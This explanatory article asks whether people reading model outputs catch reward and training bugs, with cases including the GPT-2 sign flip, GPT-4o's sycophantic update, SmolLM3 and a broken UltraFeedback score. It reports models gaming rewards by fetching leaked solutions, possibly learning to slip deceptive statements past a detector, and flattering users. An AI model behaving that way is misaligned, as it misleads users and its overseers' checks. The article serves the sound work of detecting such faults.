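# Is Human Reading of Model Outputs Still the Main Defense Against Objective Bugs?

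## What an objective bug is and what reading outputs can show

An objective bug is a defect in the code, data or configuration of a training run that makes the run optimize something other than what its developers intended. The term is used mostly in reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers score text a language model writes instead of giving it text to imitate. Unlike a crash, which developers usually notice within the hour, an objective bug lets the run finish with normal-looking charts and a model that has learned the wrong thing. For years the usual safeguard was to have a person read some of the model's outputs. How well this works depends on how the bug changes the text, which in turn depends on how training turns a score into behavior.

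### The training loop

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic training loop. The training program draws a prompt, such as a Reddit post to summarize. The model writes a complete answer, called a rollout, which also includes any commands it issues to tools along the way. A grader gives the rollout a numerical score, called the reward. An update rule then changes the model's parameters to make the words in high-scoring rollouts more probable and the words in low-scoring ones less probable. The program then repeats the process with new prompts.

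For mathematics or programming, the grader is often an ordinary program that compares the answer with a key or runs tests. Where quality is a matter of taste, developers train a second model to predict human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI did this with a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. Paid raters picked the best of four texts, and a reward model learned to predict their picks. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 to score well on the reward model over two million rollouts, each a text that GPT-2 generated. The raters made about 5,000 comparisons for simple style tasks and 60,000 for summarization, so the reward model scored far more text than people did.

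The reward is the only part of the training loop that reflects what the developers want, so if it is wrong, the model has no other way to learn what they intended.

### Reward minus drift

In most setups the quantity that training pushes up is the grader's score less a charge for drifting away from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues write it as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

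where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the rollout, $r$ the grader's score, $\pi$ the model in training and $\rho$ a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. The fraction compares how probable the two models find the same text. Averaged over the trained model's own rollouts, its logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so training as a whole maximizes

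$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Suppose the trained model is 20 times as likely as the starting model to produce some summary. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with $\beta = 0.1$, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the penalty lowers that summary's reward by 0.3 points. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in practice the program usually spreads the penalty over the tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds the grader's score at the end.

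The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text that the reward model scores sensibly, preserves some variety, and keeps the writing coherent. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 for continuations that a classifier rated as positive and removed the penalty, they got strings such as "easily easily easily!" *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with $\beta$ at zero, the objective depends only on expected reward and nothing ties the model to its starting point.

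None of this protects against a faulty $r$. Ziegler and colleagues give the form of the best possible model under this objective:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

An error that adds the same amount to every score cancels out of this expression and does no harm. An error that adds $\delta$ to the score of one kind of answer multiplies the odds of that kind by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an error of half a point, the factor is about 148, so a habit that would otherwise appear in one rollout in 1,000 would appear in about 13 percent of them. Training moves toward this optimum, but real runs stop short of it (Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap after two million rollouts). Still, a modest error in the reward can cause a large change in behavior. Because the penalty also keeps the text fluent, the result often reads well,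 which makes the error harder for a reader to notice.

### Where the defect can sit

The defect may be in the training code, the data or the grader. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a reinforcement-learning run over many training environments (tasks packaged with the software in which the model acts), gives an idea of how common such defects are. The developers audited the environments before launch, kept auditing them using the rollouts, and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some fixes may not have concerned the reward, but the published examples do. One public collection of programming tasks returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Another, SWE-Gym, left the real solution in the version history, where a model could look it up. A third included problems with empty statements. A model that trains on such tasks earns reward for finding or guessing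 the answer, although the developers meant to reward it for solving the problem.

A badly chosen goal is a different fault from an objective bug, because the code computes the reward the developers specified, but they specified the wrong one. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), for example, raters preferred summaries copied from the source, so the summarization models learned to copy.

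It can be hard to tell an objective bug from a badly chosen goal. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026), a study that deliberately plants faults in training setups, counts it as a bug when someone cuts the reward for a large treasure in a small game from 10 to 1.5, even though the program runs without errors. The study finds no code bug when a cooling controller switches its settings back and forth to reduce its immediate energy use, even though this makes it worse at staying within temperature limits over the longer run. A workable test is whether developers who saw the offending line would correct it at once, in which case it is a bug, or would have to rethink what they want to reward, in which case the goal is bad.

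### Why the reward curve is no help

A rising reward curve cannot reveal an objective bug, because it plots the faulty reward itself. Training pushes up the grader's score, so a climb shows only that the optimizer works. If the answer key is wrong, wrong answers raise the curve. The loss, the other number that engineers usually watch, can be just as misleading. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a one-line error in TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, that corrupted the calculation behind every update in the affected runs while the loss kept falling. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. Only a measurement that doesn't depend on the reward can contradict the curve. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of failed training runs, the reward stayed at 0.50 while accuracy on held-out problems fell from 26.8 to 19.9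 percent. The cause in that case was a badly designed goal, which added up several components and let a model collect points for behavior without a correct answer, but the curve would hide a coding error in the same way.

### What a bug leaves in the text

Reading outputs is also valuable because it measures the model's behavior independently of the reward. It works only to the extent that a bug visibly affects the outputs, and bugs vary widely in how much they do.

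Some objective bugs show in nearly every output. If a team wants shorter replies and means to subtract a small amount from the reward for each word, but the code adds it instead, the model will soon answer even the simplest question with text that runs to the length limit. Anyone who opens three replies will see that something is wrong. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) warns of a real bug that is similarly easy to see. Many training scripts use the same token to mark the end of a text and to pad short examples to equal length. The code then ignores the end marker along with the padding, and the trained model often keeps writing without stopping.

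Other bugs affect only a rare slice of outputs, or slightly change how often something happens. For example, a script might drop the minus signs when it loads the answer key for a set of math problems. Where the right answer is −7, the model then earns reward for 7 and not for −7. If one problem in 50 has a negative answer, 49 outputs in 50 are sound, and the other may be a page of good algebra missing only the minus sign at the end. To catch the bug, a reader has to come across one of those problems and check the answer. Even careful checking of single outputs will miss a small shift in frequency. If a model used to open 4 replies in 100 with a compliment and now does so in 7, no single reply is faulty, and only a count over many replies shows the change.

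Other bugs leave no visible mark in the outputs. Suppose developers build a detector for deceptive statements and intend only to log its score, but a wrong setting also adds the score to the reward. The model may become more honest, or it may learn to phrase deceptive statements so that the detector passes them. A person who cannot check the statements against the facts sees the same clean, agreeable text in both cases, but the configuration file shows the wrong setting. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts similar incidents, in which graders saw the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

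Whether reading reveals a bug depends partly on what the reader opens and when. If a model copies a leaked solution from the version history, it submits good code, and someone who reads only final answers will find nothing wrong. The full rollout shows the command that fetched the solution. A fault can also start in a small share of outputs and spread, because training makes whatever the faulty reward favors more frequent. An early check may therefore miss a fault that would be hard to miss later, when most of the money has been spent.

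### Who reads, and when

Human reading here means someone reading a model's outputs, or using the model, and noticing a problem. These people differ a good deal in what they see.

In a spot check, engineers on the project read samples during training or just after, usually without a fixed scheme. This is what most people in the field mean by looking at the outputs. Ziegler and colleagues routinely labeled results themselves during their experiments, and they judged the accuracy of 30 summaries per dataset for each of four models by hand.

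Paid raters read far more, but they answer a set question, such as which of four summaries is best, so they can see a fault and have no way to report it. Raters can also cause the problem. In the copying case, they strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, and the authors, reading the same material, disagreed.

Expert testers look for faults in a nearly finished model, often in a field they know well. Users come last and see more outputs than everyone else combined. Engineers, raters and testers can all act before release, but unless the developer runs a limited trial first, a bug that a user finds has already reached the public.

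Finding a bug by reading the training code, as the TRL contributor did, is also valuable human work, but it does not rely on the model's outputs.

### What would make reading the main defense

Calling human reading the main defense makes a claim about how people catch bugs in practice, and three tests are relevant to it.

One question is what first detected the bug. Whatever detected it gets the credit, even if engineers then needed a week with the code to find the cause. If an automatic test failed on Monday and a person read the odd outputs on Tuesday to see why, the test caught the bug.

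When someone notices the bug also matters. It is best to notice it early in the run, when stopping saves most of the compute. If the bug is found after the run but before release, the developer loses the run but the public is unaffected. If it is found after release, reading has helped diagnose the bug but has failed as a defense. The GPT-2 run in which a bug flipped the sign of the reward is an example of the middle case, since OpenAI noticed the fault only after training had finished.

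The last is the time a method takes, including hours of reading, delays, and false alarms that send engineers looking for faults that don't exist. No one will keep having experts read 10,000 rollouts per checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in training), even if doing so catches every bug.

On the first of these tests, a simple tally of who found each known bug will make human reading look better than it is. A bug that makes a model write something bizarre is easy to find and makes a good story, while one that leaves the text unchanged is recorded only if somebody finds it another way. Nobody knows how many bugs of the second kind remain undiscovered.

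## Bugs that people noticed by reading or using the model

In 2019, OpenAI was training a GPT-2 model to write cheerful fiction when a coding error made it write only sexually explicit text. In 2025, a ChatGPT update made the assistant so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. These are two of the most fully documented public cases in which people could see the effects of a faulty reward in a model's outputs. In both cases, people seem to have noticed signs of trouble well before OpenAI acted.

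### The reversed signs in GPT-2

The model had to continue a short excerpt from BookCorpus, a collection of fiction, by 24 tokens. Raters read four continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. The instructions, which Ziegler and colleagues reprint, told raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and not to choose it even if its attitude was positive. A reward model that learned from these picks would give explicit text its lowest scores.

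Then OpenAI reorganized some of its code, and the change flipped the sign of the reward. OpenAI notes that this error alone would normally make a model write nonsense, but the KL penalty changed sign too, so the model kept writing fluent English while training pushed it toward whatever the raters liked least. It soon produced only explicit content, even when the opening text was innocent.

Ziegler and colleagues describe the effect without printing the faulty line, so the arithmetic that follows is a reconstruction. If a bug negates the whole objective, reward and KL penalty together, training maximizes

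$$-\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho),$$

which pays the model for low scores and also for moving away from normal text. The payment for drift is by far the larger. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens at each step, so there are $50{,}257^{24}$ possible continuations, and the starting model must give the least likely of them a probability no greater than one divided by that number. A model that always wrote this continuation would have a KL divergence of at least $24 \times \ln 50{,}257$, or about 260. With $\beta = 0.1$ that is worth 26 points, whereas the reward model's scores for ordinary text had a standard deviation of 1. The best strategy would be to write gibberish. In the sentiment runs that the paper reports, the program also raised $\beta$ whenever the divergence exceeded a target of 10. With the sign reversed, each increase would have made drifting pay even better.

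To get the result that OpenAI saw, the penalty has to change sign twice, once by itself and once along with everything else:

$$-\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho).$$

The best possible model now gives each text $y$ a probability proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$. The lower a text scores, the more training favors it, but only among texts that the starting model might plausibly write. With $\beta = 0.1$, scoring one point lower than another continuation multiplies a continuation's relative odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model can therefore stay fluent and still produce what Ziegler and colleagues call "maximally bad output".

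The text was obviously wrong, and people were almost certainly reading it while the run was still going. The version of the setup that collected ratings during training sent fresh samples to Scale AI, a data-labeling company, kept at least 1,000 requests waiting at any time, and typically got answers in about 30 minutes. Ziegler and colleagues do not state that the faulty run worked this way, but they do say that the outcome could have been prevented if any rater had been able to halt training, which makes sense only if raters were seeing the explicit text. Instead, a rater who received four obscene continuations of a harmless sentence could only pick the least obscene and move on.

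The bug probably showed up in the ratings as well. To track progress, the program mixed two texts from the starting model with two from the model in training and recorded how often the trained model won. Raters had instructions never to choose explicit content, so this win rate should have fallen close to zero soon after the model changed. But the authors were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They also often missed declines in the quality of the ratings until after a run was over, sometimes well after.

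The GPT-2 case is good evidence that a person can recognize an objective bug from a handful of outputs. But reading the outputs didn't save the run, because the readers had no way to tell the people in charge.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

By 2025 OpenAI had made hands-on use of the model a regular part of its release process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review of each ChatGPT update. OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets, on mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. It also ran safety evaluations and an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Experienced model designers also spent a good deal of time talking to the model. Staff called these sessions vibe checks and hoped they would catch what the evaluations and the A/B test missed.

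The update that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025 combined several changes to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The thumbs data probably made this worse, since users sometimes favor the more agreeable answer.

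This can happen without a mistake in the code. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a plain one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points above. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.06 points lower. If another change shifts the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, its combined score is 0.02 points higher, and training starts to favor it.

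The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behavior, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, mainly because of the user trial, and has since said this was the wrong decision.

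The trial was a weaker check than it seemed, because OpenAI had just trained the model to win the kind of approval it measured. The trial counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up clicks. The testers used a different standard, because they knew OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy.

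OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, it could tell from early usage and user feedback that the model was misbehaving. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million.

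OpenAI also changed its launch rules so that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could block a launch. Previously, the evaluations that could block one had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI committed to acting on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, and promised to give spot checks more weight in the final decision. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates.

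In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, explains why this was an easy mistake to make. He estimates that a release review of this kind produces hundreds of signals, and researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. He writes that models that feel a little strange are also common, and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them.

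Hindsight may make the testers' warning look clearer than it was. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, and its account leaves out how often testers had thought an earlier one seemed slightly off when nothing was wrong. The more often that had happened, the less reason OpenAI had to act on this warning, so without that number nobody outside the company can say how unreasonable its decision was at the time.

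The GPT-4o fault was a badly weighted reward, not a coding error. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the code combined the signals as the developers intended, but the combination worked badly. Lambert calls the fault a simple training and evaluation error and rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. The fault therefore isn't an objective bug, but it is still relevant to how people detect such bugs. If a typo had given the thumbs signal ten times its intended weight, the model could have produced much the same text, and the testers would have had the same feeling about it.

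The case is less useful as a guide to what happens after a tester reports a problem. An engineer can settle a dispute over a coding error by finding the faulty line, but in April 2025 there was probably no such line, so OpenAI had to weigh a tester's impression against several favorable measurements. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix, and that a full solution would need more substantial changes to how developers train models.

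### Cases from smaller projects

A plainer example of an objective bug comes from SmolLM3, a language model whose development Hugging Face describes in *The Smol Training Playbook*. According to Dobson's summary of the playbook, *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, automated evaluations showed the model following instructions perfectly. But when the team chatted with it, it ignored their system prompts completely, because a bug had silently removed the system prompt from every training example. Another summary, jianyuh's *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), also says that the team discovered the bug by chatting informally with the model and that the standard metrics had missed it.

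This bug came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example conversations, and not from a reward. The examples had no instructions in a system prompt, so the model could not learn to obey them. The evaluations probably missed the bug because tests of instruction-following often put the instructions in the user's message. Reading saved outputs might not have helped either, if the prompts behind them had no system prompt. The team found the bug by using the model as a customer would.

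Hugging Face reports another surprise with SmolLM3, which has one mode for long reasoning and one for short answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, its median solution was about 16,000 tokens in the long mode and 2,000 in the short one. The team used reinforcement learning to improve the short mode, rewarding correct answers. The reward and performance on other tests rose, but the answers became much longer. When team members read some of them, they found that the short mode now behaved much like the long one, working through long chains of thought and repeatedly writing "Wait" before rechecking its sums.

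Here the goal was incomplete because nothing in the reward discouraged length. A chart of answer lengths was enough to reveal the change, and reading the answers showed what the extra text was. The team then subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as an answer approached a length limit and was one full point for answers over the limit. Limits of 2,500 to 3,000 tokens gave the best balance between length and accuracy.

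*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also describes a bug found by combining metrics with reading. The project trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it when they resembled critiques by people. At first the similarity score was based on recall, which rewarded covering more of the human points, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. The researchers switched to F1, which also penalizes surplus points. Late in a longer run, the responses became extremely long and the similarity reward rose implausibly, while a separate reward for the outcome fell. The model was writing the same critique over and over. Two rewards moving in opposite directions are a good reason to suspect a fault, but someone has to read the text to learn that the fault is repetition. The researchers then changed the prompt of the LLM judge that compared critiques so that it checked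 for repeated arguments first.

*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes a bug caused by reusing code. Gwern adapted the software OpenAI had released with its 2019 paper to folk tunes in ABC notation, which represents music as text. OpenAI's code gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation that lacked a period near the end. For fiction, this was a crude but sensible way to ask for complete sentences. Most ABC tunes contain no periods, so by Gwern's account every tune scored −1, good or bad. When all outputs earn the same reward, the expression for the best possible model reduces to $\rho$, the starting model, so there is nothing to learn.

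Gwern found the cause while trying to understand why the reward model's scores for music were so wrong. He had rated the samples himself, giving about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds of training and sampling, so he had a good idea of which tunes deserved a low score. When he reread the OpenAI paper, he noticed the period rule, which he had read before without thinking through its effect on music. Unlike the raters at Scale AI, he could check the code himself when he saw a strange result, and delete the rule.

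### The cases side by side

The table includes only faults that someone involved has described publicly. Its entry on the missing system prompts is based on the two summaries of Hugging Face's account.

| Fault | Visible symptom | Who noticed | When | What the automated checks showed | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: reversed signs on the reward and KL penalty (objective bug) | Nothing but sexually explicit text | Probably raters first, then the developers | After training had finished | No result reported | Ziegler and colleagues |
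| Music model: every text without a period scores −1 (objective bug) | Scores that made no sense for the tunes | Gwern, who was both developer and rater | After he switched from poetry to music | The reward itself was wrong | Gwern |
| SmolLM3: no system prompts in the training examples (objective bug) | The model ignored system prompts | Developers chatting with the model | After fine-tuning | Good scores for following instructions | Dobson; jianyuh |
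| SmolLM3: no limit on length in the reward (incomplete goal) | Long reasoning in the short-answer mode | Developers, from a length chart and by reading | During reinforcement learning experiments | Reward, test performance and length all rose | Hugging Face |
| Critique model: repetition earns reward (badly designed reward) | The same critique many times over | Developers | Late in training | Process reward and length rose, outcome reward fell | *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* |
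| GPT-4o: mis-weighted reward signals (badly chosen goal) | Flattery and excessive agreement | Some expert testers, vaguely; then users and staff | Unease before launch, clear within three days of the rollout's start | Good offline evaluations and A/B tests | OpenAI |

Users and staff also noticed the goblin metaphors, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a reward for a playful style.

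The missing system prompts are the best evidence in the table for human reading, because they were a genuine bug that a few conversations exposed even though the relevant scores were good. The GPT-4o case is nearly as strong, but the people who felt uneasy could not name the problem. For the long answers and the repeated critiques, the charts alone would have given an engineer reason to investigate, but little idea of what to look for.

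### What is missing from the record

A bug appears in a table like this only if someone notices it and thinks it worth describing publicly. Both conditions favor bugs found by human reading. As an invented example, suppose that 40 of 100 objective bugs visibly change the text. Readers find 30 of these, while code reviews and metrics find 10 of the other 60. Readers then account for three-quarters of the known bugs, although they found only 30 percent of all the bugs. If half of the bugs found through code reviews and metrics go unpublished because they seem uninteresting, the readers' share of published bugs rises to 86 percent. The same bias would arise with any figures in which visible bugs are easier to find.

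For example, the period rule was already in Gwern's code when he trained models on poetry, and he noticed nothing wrong. Poems usually contain periods, so the rule would have penalized only some of them and might at most have nudged the model toward shorter sentences. If he had never moved on to music, the bug might have stayed in his setup unnoticed. When a grader mistakenly sees a model's chain of thought, there can be even less for a reader to notice.

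Bugs that developers catch before training are also missing, in their case because they never produce any outputs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) built a suite of tests for its reward and found three ways to exploit the draft version before any model had trained on it. One was to write a fluent reasoning trace that contained no computation. If training had gone ahead with that draft, someone might have found this exploit by reading outputs, and it would now count as a success for human reading. Most projects probably don't mention such early fixes.

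Metrics can also expose faults without a reader. In the run that *What Broke & Why* describes, accuracy on held-out problems showed that the model was getting worse while its reward held up. Later, at step 1302, the outputs grew uncontrollably long. The team doubled the maximum length, but the run collapsed again at step 1416, so they blamed the structure of the reward. Someone reading the overlong outputs might well have suspected the length limit too.

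Some of the missing cases would favor human reading. An engineer who opens ten samples after the first hour of a run, sees nonsense, fixes a typo and restarts is unlikely to write an article about it. Published cases therefore tend to involve bugs that lasted long enough to become embarrassing or expensive. This may partly explain why the table has no example of a person stopping a faulty run in its first hours.

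The published cases also leave out false alarms, because people don't publish accounts of testers disliking a model that turned out to be fine. These cases show that human reading sometimes catches bugs that don't show up in the scores, but not what share of bugs it catches or how often it leads to false alarms. Measuring either would require planting bugs in some training runs, leaving others bug-free, and asking people to tell them apart from the outputs.

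## Choosing which outputs to read and recording what is found

In most published cases, people came across the fault while rating texts, chatting with the model or following up an odd chart. Engineers have long advised one another to read outputs deliberately, as a routine part of training. But a run can produce millions of outputs, so the value of this advice depends on which few dozen a person reads and what else is on the screen.

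### Where the advice comes from

The researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a well-known version in the 2019 blog post *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*. He starts by observing that training "fails silently". Misconfigured code usually runs, but the network works a bit worse than it should. In one example, a programmer means to cap the gradients, the quantities used to update the network, but caps the loss by mistake, so the most unusual examples have no effect on training. Such errors are hard to catch with ordinary software tests because the code is valid and only the logic is wrong.

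Karpathy spent hours scanning thousands of training examples before writing any network code, and found duplicates, corrupted images and corrupted labels this way. He then sorted the examples by anything he could measure, because the outliers "almost always" exposed a bug in the data or its preparation. He also advised looking at the data immediately before it enters the network, once every processing step that could have damaged it has run.

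His post is mainly about data that exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning, much of the training data is the model's own rollouts, so his reasons for inspecting a dataset also apply to reading rollouts.

In February 2023, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said that inspecting data by hand probably has the best "value-to-prestige ratio" of any activity in machine learning (reposted in Willison, 2025). The low prestige may be why people neglect this work.

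Courses now teach this advice as a method. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) draw on courses they had given to more than 700 engineers and product managers. They recommend spending 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. In their own projects, error analysis and evaluation took 60 to 80 percent of development time. Their students mostly build products with existing models, but much of the method also applies to training.

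Anthropic similarly does not take a test score at face value until someone has examined the test and read some transcripts (full records of what the model did), according to its January 2026 post *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found several defects, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". That grader would also have penalized correct answers if it had been used in training. After the defects were fixed and the model ran in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95 percent.

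A good score needs the same scrutiny. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, was about to report a large improvement in a newer model. He opened the transcripts first and saw that the model had begun adding row limits to its database queries. The limits happened to avoid a bug in the test software, and much of the improvement disappeared when he fixed the bug.

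### How many teams follow it

Few published papers seem to report this kind of reading. For *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021), van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues reviewed the papers from three text generation conferences, held in 2010, 2015 and 2020. Of the 71 papers that presented a system for writing text, only five contained an error analysis, in which someone identifies the errors in a sample of outputs, sorts them into categories and reports the counts. About 24 others mentioned errors. The share with an error analysis was rising, but in 2020 it was still only 4 papers in 35. Some researchers may have read plenty of outputs without writing about it.

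Surveys of companies give a more favorable but unclear picture. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74 percent of respondents said that people checked their systems' outputs, and 52 percent said they used an LLM judge. These figures cover only 31 systems, and the 74 percent includes customers and experts who approve individual answers during normal use, which differs from a developer reading a sample to look for bugs. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 70 percent left testing to developers as a side task, while 26 percent had no explicit criteria for judging outputs.

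Neither survey included a question on how often teams read rollouts during reinforcement learning. Reading outputs is well-established advice, but the evidence on how much teams do it in daily training work is largely anecdotal.

### Ways of drawing the sample

A reader can choose outputs in several ways, and each exposes a different set of faults.

| Choice of outputs | Faults it tends to expose | Faults it tends to miss |
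|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | Common faults of any kind, including unexpected ones | Rare faults and those in seldom-used environments |
| A fixed number per environment | Faults confined to one environment | Rare faults inside a large environment |
| Highest and lowest rewards | Inverted scores, broken graders, tricks that earn reward | Faults that leave the reward near the middle |
| Largest changes since the last checkpoint | New habits | Faults present from the start, slow drift |
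| The same fixed prompts each time | Gradual change on known tasks | Anything those prompts don't trigger |

A random sample lets a reader estimate a fault's prevalence, the share of all outputs that show it. If that share is $p$ and the reader draws $n$ outputs at random, the expected number of faulty ones is $np$. The share of faulty outputs in the sample is thus an unbiased estimate of $p$, and it gets more precise as $n$ grows. In a sorted sample, the share can be far from $p$. The ten outputs with the highest rewards might all use a trick that appears in only one output in 500, or they might include no examples of a trick that is common elsewhere.

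Drawing a fixed number from each environment is a sensible response to runs with many environments. If one environment supplies 1 percent of the rollouts, a random sample of 100 has about a 37 percent chance of containing nothing from it. But pooling equal numbers from each gives a distorted prevalence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of a run's rollouts are mathematics problems, of which 1 percent are faulty, and 10 percent are programming tasks, of which 30 percent are faulty. A reader who takes 50 from each will find about 15 or 16 faults in 100 outputs. The true prevalence is 3.9 percent. The reader can recover it by weighting each environment by its share of the run:

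$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h \frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

Here $W_h$ is environment $h$'s share of all rollouts, $n_h$ is the number of rollouts read from it, and $k_h$ is the number of those with the fault. In the example, the corrected estimate is on average $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.039$. The correction works only if the reader picks rollouts at random within each environment.

When time is short, the best environments to open first are those where every rollout fails. Anthropic writes that with the strongest models, a success rate of zero over many attempts usually means the task is broken.

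In 2023, sorting answers by score helped uncover a bug in UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a language model had scored and critiqued answers to more than 60,000 prompts. Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling software, was preparing to train a model on the dataset. Its staff sorted the preferred answers by score, highest first, and noticed that many looked poor. When they displayed the written critiques beside the scores, they found harsh criticism next to a perfect 10. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023) explains that a bug was turning some of the lowest scores into high ones. Training on the overall score would have taught a model to prefer some of the worst answers.

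Argilla narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples, roughly 3 percent of the dataset. A person reading 30 preferred answers at random would have seen about one of them and might well have blamed a careless rating. dvsrepo instead read a few hundred of the answers with a score of 10 and judged from their critiques that most were useless. Argilla then tried to find the remaining cases with a program that rates the sentiment of text. The program's ratings needed checking too, since it rated a critique of an assistant that had produced no output as 99 percent positive.

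Looking for the largest changes since the last checkpoint takes more preparation, because both checkpoints have to answer the same prompts. The reader then opens the pairs of answers that differ most in reward, length or wording. A model's answers vary between attempts, so some large differences will be due to chance. Averaging over several attempts per prompt removes much of this noise. Comparing the latest checkpoint with the starting model also helps, because a habit that grows a little at every checkpoint may never look like a large change between consecutive checkpoints.

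Fixed prompts make drift easier to see, since the task stays the same. Karpathy recommends watching predictions on one fixed batch throughout training, and says this often reveals instability. But developers can get to know the prompts and fix whatever goes wrong on them, so van Miltenburg and colleagues advise against analyzing samples that developers examined while building the system. A fixed set can also leave out the relevant feature, as a set without system prompts would have in the SmolLM3 case.

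All the targeted methods depend on someone's idea of where faults are likely to be. Husain and Shankar's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (2025) therefore recommends keeping some random outputs in every batch. A batch of 50 outputs from a checkpoint might contain 20 random outputs, 10 with the highest rewards, 10 with the lowest and 10 answers to fixed prompts. Only the 20 random outputs should count toward an estimate of how common a fault is.

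### Reading the reward beside the output

An invented example shows how much difference the scores can make. A team trains a model to answer short factual questions. The grader works correctly, but a line of code reverses the sign of its scores before the update. The run is still in its first hour, so the model has barely changed, and about 70 percent of its answers are good.

One engineer opens ten answers at random and finds seven good and three poor. This is what the starting model would have produced, so the engineer sees no reason to worry. A second engineer sorts 1,000 answers by reward and opens five from each end:

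| Reward | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | How many miles is 5 km? | Kilometers measure length. |
| 2.7 | What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney. |
| 2.6 | How long should I boil an egg? | It depends. |
| 2.4 | Who wrote *Emma*? | Emma is a first name. |
| 2.3 | What is 15 percent of 80? | 15. |
| −2.2 | At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | 100 °C, or 212 °F. |
| −2.4 | Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot. |
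| −2.5 | What is 12 times 12? | 144. |
| −2.7 | What is Spanish for "thank you"? | Gracias. |
| −2.8 | How many days are in a leap year? | 366. |

The five answers with the highest rewards are all bad, and the five with the lowest are all good. If rewards were unrelated to quality, the chance of this would be $0.3^5 \times 0.7^5$, or about 1 in 2,400, and with a working reward it would be even smaller. The second engineer can stop the run after reading ten answers, while the first would have to wait until training had made bad answers noticeably more common.

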